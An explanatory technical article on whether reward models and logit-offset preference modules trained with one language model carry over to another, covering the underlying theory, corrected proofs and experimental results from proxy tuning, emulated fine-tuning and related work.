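# Portability of Preference Modules Across Different Base Language Models

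## What is a preference module, and what does it mean for one to be portable?

A preference module is a separate component that scores or steers a language model's output according to learned preferences. It usually learns them from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The best-known example is the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers normally build a preference module with one language model and use it on that same model. The module is portable to the extent that it also works on a different language model, which may be larger, newer or from another company.

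### From predicting text to preferring it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The fixed rule that cuts text into tokens is the tokenizer. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe the usual way of making one, byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pair of tokens that occurs most often. Two developers who run this procedure on different text, or stop at different vocabulary sizes, end up with different tokens.

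The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax gives probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. To write text, the system draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four leaves them unchanged, while adding 5 to one raises that word's probability and lowers the others.

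A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. For example, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network. Developers usually start with examples of instructions and good responses, then train on preferences.

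Preference data consists of pairs, each with one prompt, two answers, and a label for the better answer. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which the model that the developers want to improve writes both answers and a human labeler picks one. The reward model then typically starts as a copy of that model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. This matters for portability because a reward model made this way has one model's tokenizer and internal representations, and has been trained only on that model's answers.

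To train it, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*).

When the two answers score the same, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen answer leads by 2 points, σ gives 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 3 from one reward model can't be meaningfully compared with a score of 3 from another.

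There are two common ways to put the scores to work. In reinforcement learning, the language model (here called the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this drives the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this training, and maximise

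average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over answers the policy writes. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. This objective has an exact solution, and the theory of transfer between models depends on it.

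The other way leaves the weights unchanged. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

### Four kinds of module

Modules differ in how much of an answer they need before they can score it, and in what they return.

| Module | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer reward model | A prompt and a finished answer | One number |
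| Process reward model or value function | A prompt and an unfinished answer | A score for each step, or an estimate of the reward to come |
| Autoregressive reward model | A prompt and an unfinished answer | A log-probability for every possible next token |
| Logit offset | A prompt and an unfinished answer | An amount to add to the logit of every possible next token |

The plainest form of the Bradley-Terry loss produces a whole-answer reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal state at the last token of the answer. This suits best-of-N and reinforcement learning but is awkward for steering a text while the language model is still writing it. Xu and colleagues point out that such a module has trained only on complete answers, so its scores for partial answers are unreliable. The alternative is to finish the whole answer once for each candidate token and score the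 results, which is very slow.

Process reward models and value functions are easy to confuse because both evaluate unfinished answers. A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning, often as correct, neutral or incorrect. A value function estimates how much reward the answer will earn if a given model completes it. Given the first half of a correct but difficult proof, a process reward model should approve the steps whoever wrote them, while a value function should give a high estimate if a strong model will continue and a low one if a weak model will. Lambert notes that the training targets of a value function usually come from the current policy's own answers, and change as that policy changes. The distinction can be unclear in practice, because some developers label a step by letting a model continue from it many times and counting how often the final answer is right.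 The scores of a process reward model trained on such labels partly reflect the labelling model's abilities.

An autoregressive reward model has the architecture of an ordinary language model, and the name refers to writing from left to right, one token at a time. Xu and colleagues define the reward of an answer as the sum of the log-probabilities that this module assigns to its tokens:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ log π_r( token *t* | prompt, earlier tokens ).

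The training uses the same preference pairs and almost the same loss as before, but the total reward now splits into a separate reward for each token, available before the model has written the next one. To steer a frozen language model, the system multiplies that model's probability for each candidate token by the module's probability raised to the power 1/β, rescales the products to sum to one, and draws a token. Each new token requires one pass through each network. *UniARM* (2026) keeps the same definition.

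The logit offset needs no reward model at all. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, start from a small model in two versions, before and after tuning, and run both beside a large untuned model. At every token they compute

new logits = large model + (small tuned model − small untuned model)

and apply softmax to the result. The bracket is the offset. It records what tuning did to the small model's predictions, and it is closely related to the implicit reward, the log of the ratio between the tuned and untuned probabilities. In the four-word example, suppose that the small tuned model gives "your" a logit of 2.0 where the untuned version gives 0.5, and that the two agree on the other three words. The offset is then 1.5 for "your" and zero elsewhere. The large model's logit for "your" rises from 0.1 to 1.6 and its probability from .15 to .44, while "all" drops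 from .44 to .29. A small tuned model in this role, like an autoregressive reward model, is a guide model: its next-token predictions steer a model that nobody has retrained.

### Why move a module to another model

Developers train the module on a source model, or on that model's outputs, and later apply it to a different model, the target model. In the example just given, the small model is the source and the large one is the target.

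People want portable modules largely because base models go out of date quickly. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, call this an overlooked problem. A base model's knowledge ages and better models appear, as when Llama 3 followed Llama 2, and soon afterwards Llama 3.2 followed 3.1. Anyone who tuned the old model for ten tasks then has to repeat all ten tuning runs. Larger models also cost more to tune, so an organisation that can afford to tune a model with 7 billion weights may be unable to tune one with 70 billion. Preferences also vary between users, and Xu and colleagues observe that conventional tuning needs a new run for every balance between, say, helpfulness and harmlessness. With separate modules, a user can change the balance by changing the weight on each module's scores.

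In other cases tuning is impossible because the developer keeps the weights private. The remaining options depend on what the developer releases. Best-of-N with a whole-answer reward model needs only finished text. The method of Liu and colleagues, in its basic form, needs the logits for the entire vocabulary at every step, which is much more than many commercial services provide. Reinforcement learning on the target needs the weights, so an outsider cannot use a portable reward model this way, but the owner of the weights can use one to avoid collecting preference pairs again. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, lists reuse as one advantage of a trained reward model and recommends methods that leave the weights unchanged where tuning is infeasible or too expensive.

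Portability requires extra computation every time the model runs. A logit offset runs three networks where a tuned model would need one, and best-of-N generates N answers and keeps only one.

### How to tell whether the transfer worked

A natural yardstick is the result that direct tuning of the target would have given. Liu and colleagues call their measure the gap closed:

gap closed = (target with module − untuned target) / (directly tuned target − untuned target).

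If a target model scores 40 on a test untuned, 70 with the module, and 80 after direct tuning, the module has closed 30/40, or 75%, of the gap. The figure can exceed 100%, because a module can do better than direct tuning. It becomes erratic when direct tuning achieves little. If direct tuning raises the score only from 40 to 42, one point of noise in the score with the module shifts the figure by 50 percentage points. The figure also can't be calculated unless someone has tuned the target directly, which rules it out for many closed models. A high figure does not show that the large target was worth running, unless the target with the module also beats the small tuned model on its own.

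A low figure does not show what went wrong. A module is portable only if three conditions hold, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a bank has built a module with model A so that its chat assistant answers questions about accounts correctly and courteously, and now wants to use the module with model B.

The module must be able to read B's output. Suppose the module is a logit offset with one entry for each of A's 32,000 tokens, while B has 100,000 tokens. Entry 5,000 may stand for "loan" in A's vocabulary and "ing" in B's, so adding the offset to B's logits would change the scores of the wrong tokens. The module's preferences are still right, and would improve B's output if they could be applied. A reward model that scores whole answers avoids this problem because it takes plain text and applies its own tokenizer. Modules that work token by token need special methods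 to handle mismatched tokenizers.

The module must also score B's output correctly. Suppose the bank's module is now a reward model that scores whole answers. Among A's answers, the good ones gave exact figures and the bad ones were vague, so the module learned to reward exact figures. B gives exact figures even when it has made them up. The module can read B's answers and B responds to training, but the training now pushes B toward confident errors. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the texts a module trained on and the texts it must now score. The usual check is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the module ranks the same way as the true preference. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when the benchmark's answers differ much from those of the model being trained. For the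 bank, this means testing the module on pairs of answers that B wrote.

Besides scoring B's answers correctly, the module must help B improve in training. Suppose it ranks B's answers perfectly but scores nearly all of them between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas A's answers ranged over most of the scale. Reinforcement learning then has very little difference in reward to learn from. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, taken over the answers the policy is likely to write. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so, other things equal, a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

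The variance depends on both the module and the policy, so the best reward model for A need not be the best for B. Razin and colleagues prove this using two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never writes the first answer learns very little from the first reward model but learns quickly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite habits. The proof assumes a simplified policy in which every possible answer has its own adjustable logit, whereas the bound on training time also covers ordinary language models.

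Best-of-N depends only on how the module ranks the answers, so a correct ranking selects the best answer whether its score leads by 0.001 or by 1. The bank's module could therefore fail as a training signal for B and still work well for choosing among B's answers. However, it can only choose from what B has written, so if all eight of B's answers are wrong, the customer gets a wrong answer.

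## Why should a preference learned on one model apply to another?

The theoretical case for portability starts from the reinforcement learning objective of the previous section, which is average reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. The best policy under this objective is the reference model's distribution multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward. This suggests one could extract the factor from one model and multiply another model's distribution by it.

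### Separating the reward from the base model

Take a single prompt. Let ref(*y*) be the reference model's probability for answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) the reward for that answer. The optimal policy is

tuned(*y*) = ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer whose reward is β higher than another's gains a factor of *e*, about 2.7, relative to it.

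To see why this is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log(tuned(*y*)/ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective, for an arbitrary policy, leaves

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference) = β log *Z* − β × KL(policy ‖ tuned).

*Z* does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the tuned distribution maximises the objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the full derivation. The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a real network with limited training only gets near the optimum.

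*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. On this reading, moving a preference to a new model means applying old evidence to a new prior. Similarly, two doctors who disagree about how likely a disease is can both use the same test result, though they may still disagree afterwards. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same Bayesian equivalence to agents that take a series of actions.

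### Recovering the reward from a tuned model

Given a tuned model and its reference, the rearranged equation also yields the reward for which that tuned model would be optimal. The term β log *Z* is the same for every answer to a prompt, so dropping it changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. The remaining term, β log(tuned(*y*)/ref(*y*)), is the implicit reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues use it in place of a reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry loss, which lets them train a language model directly on preference pairs.

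They also prove that every reward function has exactly one equivalent of this form. Two reward functions count as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. The proof requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero.

Chijiwa and colleagues state a similar one-to-one correspondence in their Proposition 3.1, with β set to 1, but the condition they print is wrong. It requires the reward, log(tuned/ref), to average 1 over the reference model's outputs. That average is actually −KL(ref ‖ tuned), which is never positive. Instead, exp(reward) averages 1, because weighting tuned(*y*)/ref(*y*) by ref(*y*) gives tuned(*y*), and the tuned probabilities sum to 1 over all answers. The correspondence holds with this correction, and the corrected identity also matters for long answers.

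Anyone can compute the ratio of a tuned model's probabilities to the original model's, however the developers tuned it, so the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence that it expresses a preference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that one can treat almost any two models as if one were the reward-tuned version of the other. The ratio includes every difference between the two models, such as formatting habits and facts lost in training.

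### Swapping in the target

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, take the implicit reward from one model and make a different model the reference. They call the result emulated fine-tuning:

guided target(*y*) ∝ target(*y*) × tuned source(*y*) / source base(*y*).

The symbol ∝ means equality after rescaling the products to add up to 1. The β cancels because the implicit reward contains a factor of β and the solution divides by it. Taking logarithms gives the logit offset of proxy tuning, now derived from an objective.

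Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small base model spreads its probability over his birth year and two possible cities. The small tuned model answers with a city, as the user wanted, but not reliably the right one. The ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the base model's is higher for cities than for years. A large base model has the facts right but may answer with the year, and multiplying its probabilities by this ratio produces the right city.

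One can also raise the ratio to a power α to make the guidance stronger or weaker, as *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) does when it adds one model's offset to another. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that for a single model this is equivalent to training with a penalty of β/α. When they asked a 7-billion-weight chat model how to make a fake credit card, it refused clearly at a power of 1, but at a power of 10 its refusal was starting to lose coherence.

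To see what the swap carries over, suppose the bank from the previous section has tuned its source model to open replies more formally, and that only three opening words are possible.

| Opening word | Source base | Tuned source | Ratio | Target base | Target × ratio | Guided target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| "Hello" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
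| "Thanks" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The products add up to 0.74, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. "Hello" is the most likely word in the tuned source, but "Thanks" is the most likely in the guided target, even though tuning never changed its probability. The module transfers changes in odds, so guidance makes "Hello" five times more likely relative to "Hey" in the target, just as tuning did in the source, but "Hello" started from a much lower base in the target.

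Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the bank tuned the source. If it used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and reached the optimum, then tuning the target directly with the same reward and the same β would also give 0.32, 0.27 and 0.41, so the guided target is exactly right. But if the bank fine-tuned the source on example replies, 60% of which opened with "Hello", the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the examples, whichever base it starts from. Direct tuning would then push the target towards 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. The offset falls short of this because it corrects the source's starting point instead of the target's.

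This second case is common. Two of the three model families in Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, Vicuna and Falcon, got their chat behaviour from supervised training on example conversations. For such models, the swap is only an approximation, even for a single token, and it works well only where the two base models start with similar probabilities.

### Ratios of very small probabilities

The same formula can also push the target much too far. Here the source's tuning has made only modest changes:

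| Opening word | Source base | Tuned source | Ratio | Target base | Target × ratio | Guided target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey" | 0.7000 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| "Hello" | 0.2999 | 0.39 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| "Greetings" | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.84 |

Tuning raised the source's probability of opening with "Greetings" from 0.01% to 1%. The untuned target opens with the word 5% of the time, and the guided target does so 84% of the time. The guided target's rate is so high because guidance applies the source's hundredfold increase to a model that was already 500 times as likely as the untuned source to open with the word.

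If the factor of 100 were an accurate reward, 84% would be the correct answer. The preference would be very strong, and the tuned source would use "Greetings" so little only because its base almost never did. But the factor depends on the source base's estimate for a word it writes once in ten thousand replies. Raising that estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, to 0.001, with "Hello" at 0.299, would cut the guided target's use of "Greetings" from 84% to 35%.

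Christian and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared models from the Gemma and Llama families. The raw log-ratios were largest for "junk" tokens that neither model would write in reply to the prompt, so they multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities for that token. In the table, this lowers the score for "Greetings" from 4.6 to 0.02, below the 0.09 for "Hello". However, they used the weighting to measure how models differ and did not test it for steering text.

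Mitchell and colleagues have a remedy for steering. They view their formula as the tuned source's probability for a token multiplied by a weight, which is the target base's probability divided by the source base's. For "Greetings", the weight is 500. They then find the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities under the tuned source add up to more than a threshold, and set the weight to 1 for every token outside it. With a threshold of 0.95, the set contains only "Hey" and "Hello", so "Greetings" gets a weight of 1 and its probability falls to about 1%.

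In a test with two sizes of Llama 2, the filter made little difference. GPT-4 counted 0.300 factual errors per prompt without it and 0.289 with a threshold of 0.95, but 0.352 with a threshold of 0.9. Explosive ratios may therefore be uncommon, or mostly harmless, when both models come from the same family. The filter also discards the target's contribution wherever the small model underrates a correct word, which may explain the worse result at 0.9.

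### The missing look-ahead

Both tables concern a single token. For a whole answer, the formula multiplies the target's probability for the entire text by the source's ratio for the same text. Sampling directly from the resulting distribution is infeasible because the normalising constant sums over every possible answer. Mitchell and colleagues instead approximate it by applying the formula at each token and rescaling each time, as do Liu, Guo and colleagues.

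This leaves out a term. The exact rule for the next token is

exact probability ∝ target's probability × source's ratio × expected future ratio.

The expected future ratio is an average over all the ways the target might continue after that token. For each continuation, the source's ratios for its tokens are multiplied together, and the resulting product is weighted by the target's probability of that continuation.

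If the target is the source base, this average is always 1, by the same identity that corrects Proposition 3.1. The token-by-token rule then reproduces the tuned source exactly. For any other target, the average generally differs from 1. When one token is left to write, the average is the total of the "Target × ratio" column, which is 0.74 in the first table and 5.95 in the second.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the token-by-token rule gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each as the first token. The second token follows the first table after A and the second table after B. The exact rule multiplies A's weight by 0.74 and B's by 5.95, so B comes first 89% of the time.

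*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) helps interpret the missing term. It shows that, for an optimally tuned source, β times a token's log-ratio equals the token's immediate reward plus the resulting change in a value function. An offset therefore includes a forecast of how well the source will do after that token, and the missing term replaces this with a forecast for the target.

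This matters most when the target is more capable than the source. Suppose a maths problem can be solved by algebra or by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.5. When they use algebra, the source base succeeds 10% of the time and the target 90%. Both succeed half the time by trial and error. Tuning rightly steers the source away from algebra, but the offset then steers the target away from algebra too, even though the target is good at it. The expected future ratio is about 4.1 for algebra and 1 for trial and error, so the token-by-token rule gives algebra about a quarter of the relative weight it should have.

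In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) measured how much the token-by-token approximation matters in practice. They used reinforcement learning to train 20 versions of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on simple rewards such as readability and vocabulary diversity, and combined the log-ratios of two, four or eight versions at a time. They estimated the exact distribution by reweighting token-by-token samples, which works because the exact distribution equals the token-by-token one multiplied by the total from each rescaling step, apart from a constant for each prompt.

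The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.62 to 2.72 nats per 96-token response (a nat is the unit when the logarithms are natural), but the average reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, the exact distribution was further than the token-by-token one from the policy that reinforcement learning produced. The two-token example suggests that this may happen because the exact rule favours whichever path leads to the largest ratios, including ratios that are large by mistake.

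These results support the approximation, but only for models that share a base. The look-ahead term differed from 1 here because the experiment combined several modules, and a more capable target could make it differ for other reasons. Reweighting also becomes less efficient as the gap grows; at 2.72 nats, the effective sample size was only 11% of the number of samples.

Another remedy is to approximate the distribution over whole answers directly, which takes more computation for each prompt. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) does this with ordinary reward models and reports 57% higher average accuracy than a single generation across several benchmarks.

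### How similar must the base models be?

Chijiwa and colleagues give a guarantee for base models that are close together (Proposition 3.2). Suppose that KL(source base ‖ target base) is at most ε, and that the largest value of exp(reward) is at most *C* times its mean under the source base. Then the KL divergence between the guided source and the guided target is O(√ε), meaning at most a constant times √ε for small ε, so the guided models become identical as the base models do.

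The difficulty is that the guarantee's constant grows with *C*. For an implicit reward, the mean of exp(reward) is 1, so *C* is the largest ratio in the table, which is 2 in the first example and 100 in the second. A single rare token can therefore determine how strong the guarantee is.

In the second example the base models are close, with ε = 0.051 nats. The proof bounds the gap between the tuned source and the guided target by the sum of *C*ε and log(1 + *C*√(2ε)), which are 5.1 and 3.5 nats, for a total of 8.6. The actual gap is 1.77 nats. Before guidance, the target was only 0.04 nats from the tuned source, so the module made the two far less alike. In the first example, guidance reduced the distance from 0.77 to 0.24 nats.

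The proof also contains an error. To obtain *C*ε, it replaces every weight in a sum with the largest one, but some terms in that sum are negative, and giving those more weight lowers the total. Adding *C*√(ε/2) repairs the step. The bound is still O(√ε), but in the second example it rises to about 25 nats. With *C* = 100, either version guarantees a gap below 0.1 nats only if the base models are within a millionth of a nat of each other.

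Closeness to the guided source is also an odd goal when the target is the better model. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the benefit comes from the large model predicting a different city than the small one.

Hamidieh and colleagues prove a more relevant result. Suppose the implicit reward is within δ of the true reward for every possible answer, ignoring any constant that depends only on the prompt. Then the exact guided policy comes within 2δ of the best achievable value of the KL-penalised objective. They state this for modules that share a base with the model being guided, but the proof works for any reference model, including a new target. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the implicit reward is never off by more than 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.1, however different the two base models are.

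The condition is hard to meet because it covers every possible answer. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that a large error on an answer the guided model sometimes writes can ruin the result without affecting the measured fit, if that answer is missing from the test sample. "Greetings" would be an example if its factor of 100 were wrong. A developer who checked the module on 1,000 replies from the source base would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the word, while 1,000 replies from the target would contain it about 50 times.

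## How much of a small model's tuning reaches a larger model of the same family?

Models in the same family have similar training data and usually share a tokenizer, so a small model's logit offset is easiest to apply to a larger model in its own family. In experiments so far, the offset transfers an assistant's manner of answering almost completely. It transfers less of tuning's effect on reasoning, and the guided large model is often only slightly better than the small tuned model that guides it.

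### From toxicity control to proxy tuning

The technique began as a way to stop GPT-2 from writing toxic text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic online comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert). At every token they computed

new logits = target + α × (expert − anti-expert),

where α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 2, the chance that GPT-2 Large would write something toxic at least once in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 13%. An expert and anti-expert made from the much smaller GPT-2 Small cut it to 12%, but the text became less fluent.

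In 2024 Liu and colleagues turned this into proxy tuning, the logit offset described in the first section. They set α to 1 and used a small tuned model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert. The offset includes everything that tuning changed in the small model, not just a single attribute as in the earlier version.

The two methods also treat rare tokens differently. Before adding the offset, Liu, Sap and colleagues discard every token outside the target's nucleus, the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. In the previous section's second example, this would have removed "Greetings" before the offset could inflate its probability. Proxy tuning keeps the whole vocabulary, so the offset can make the target use a format it would almost never produce on its own. In one experiment, the source had learned to put four hash symbols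 before the final answer to an arithmetic problem, and at least 99.7% of the guided targets' answers did the same. A nucleus filter would probably have prevented this.

### Llama 2, test by test

In their main 2024 experiment, Liu and colleagues took the offset from Llama 2 7B and its chat version and applied it to the untuned 13B and 70B models (B stands for billions of weights). They tested the results on open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm), arithmetic word problems (GSM), prompts full of hateful statements (ToxiGen), and misleading questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form (TruthfulQA). They report that, averaged over the five measures, the offset closed 91.1% of the gap at 13B and 88.1% at 70B. Their scores for the 70B target, with the share of the gap closed on each test, are as follows.

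| Measure (%) | Untuned 70B | 7B chat alone | 70B with offset | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

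The mean of the last column is 87%, close to the published figure, but no single test is very close to that mean. On AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen, the untuned model fails largely because it continues the text instead of responding to it. A small model can supply the habit of responding, which closes nearly the whole gap. Arithmetic also requires every step to be correct, and the offset closes only about half the gap there.

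The 121% also raises the average; the mean of the other four is 79%. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning damages some of a model's knowledge, and that steering preserves it by leaving the weights alone. In the open-ended test, 92.3% of the guided 70B model's answers were truthful, compared with 85.8% of the chat model's, and they were almost as informative as the chat model's. But in the multiple-choice version the chat model scores 9 points higher, which is hard to explain if it has lost the relevant knowledge. The guided model may instead be wording its answers more cautiously.

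### Is the large model worth running?

The untuned 70B model is a very low starting point. By the same gap-closed formula used for the guided model, the 7B chat model alone closes 76% of the gap on average. Adding the 70B model raises this to 87%, and the system then runs 84 billion weights for every token instead of 7 billion.

A stricter measure starts from the small tuned model and asks how much of the benefit of size the guided target captures:

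scale gain captured = (guided target − small tuned model) / (directly tuned target − small tuned model).

For the 70B target, this share is 70% on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The other two tests give no useful figure because the 70B chat model does no better on them than the 7B chat model.

Code is the clearest case where a large model adds little. Liu and colleagues took the offset from Code Llama 7B Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on code. The scores are the percentage of problems where at least one of ten attempts passes the tests.

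| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B with offset | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 70B with offset | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 13B code model | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B code model | 89.2 | 67.6 |

The guided targets scored much higher than their untuned versions, by 32 points for the 13B model on CodexEval. But in three of the four comparisons, the small code model alone did better than the guided target. To explain this, Liu and colleagues rearrange the equation as the small code model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. They suggest that additional general pretraining does not help a model that has already specialised. However, the 70B code model beats the 7B one by 20 points on CodexEval, so size helps when the large model itself is trained on code, and the difference between two general-purpose models doesn't include that benefit.

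Fine-tuning on a single task gave better results. The offset from a source trained on GSM's practice problems closed 76% of the 70B target's gap on GSM, compared with 53% for the chat model's offset, and captured 49% of the scale gain. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it captured 95% of the scale gain, since the larger model can already answer more of the questions. The 13B target gained almost nothing from its size on TriviaQA, scoring 55.9 against 55.8 for the small source.

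### Facts from the target, helpfulness from the source

Mitchell and colleagues also used the small tuned model's score as the baseline for measuring improvement. They guided a large base model with a small model's offset, and did the reverse. The models came from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with targets of up to 180 billion weights. The prompts were 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where users explain difficult subjects simply. They used GPT-4 to count factual errors and estimate how likely a critical user was to be satisfied.

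Adding a small model's tuning offset to a large base model captured nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large one. Adding a large model's offset to a small base model improved helpfulness more. This suggests that a larger base model improves factual accuracy, while much of the helpfulness depends on the size of the model that was tuned. A developer who transfers a small model's preferences to a large model should therefore expect the result to reflect the small model's standard for a good answer.

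The measurements depend heavily on GPT-4. In a check on 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This is reassuring about GPT-4's reliability, but the disagreements also show how hard it is to judge whether an answer contains a factual error.

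The same study directly tested portable preferences. Mitchell and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed the two offsets in different proportions. Changing the proportions smoothly traded one quality against the other without retraining. Applying the mixtures to the 70B base model improved the available trade-offs.

### Which words change

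Liu and colleagues measured how much the offset raised the probability of each token that the guided 13B model generated. In the equations of its arithmetic answers, the average rise was 0.131 on the left of the equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where it gives the result. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most were in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide".

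They conclude that tuning mainly affects reasoning and style and adds little knowledge. The arithmetic comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. An untuned model probably already gives the correct result a high probability once the left side of the equation is complete, so tuning has less room to increase it.

The changes are also sparse, which Mitchell and colleagues use to speed up generation. The small tuned model drafts several tokens, the two untuned models check the whole draft at once, and the system keeps everything up to the first disagreement. Drafting raised the speed of a guided Llama 2 70B from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second on the Reddit questions without changing the output. The 70B model by itself, without drafting, produced 9.3 tokens per second.

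A user can also adjust α. As Liu and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, truthfulness increased steadily, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline more questions. When the small model's training uses the large model's logits, *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) recommends keeping the weight consistent between training and use, and warns that too large a weight makes the small model copy the large one's errors.

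### Newer models

The closest replication on newer models is *RAST*, by Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025). They took offsets from Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and applied them to the untuned 32B model. That model averaged 45.3% accuracy on six mathematics tests on its own and 58.8% after direct reinforcement learning.

| Source of the offset | Tuned source alone | 32B with offset | Average gap closed |
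|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | – | 49.3% | 27% |
| 7B | 50.9% | 53.7% | 63% |
| 14B | 53.5% | 56.2% | 85% |

The 27% figure reflects a correction to an error in the published results. For the 1.5B source on the Minerva test, Ouyang and colleagues report a recovery of 84.1%, but their own accuracies (21.0 untuned, 25.1 guided, 33.6 directly tuned) give 33%. The 1.5B source was also at a disadvantage because it was trained with a different prompt from the one used in the test.

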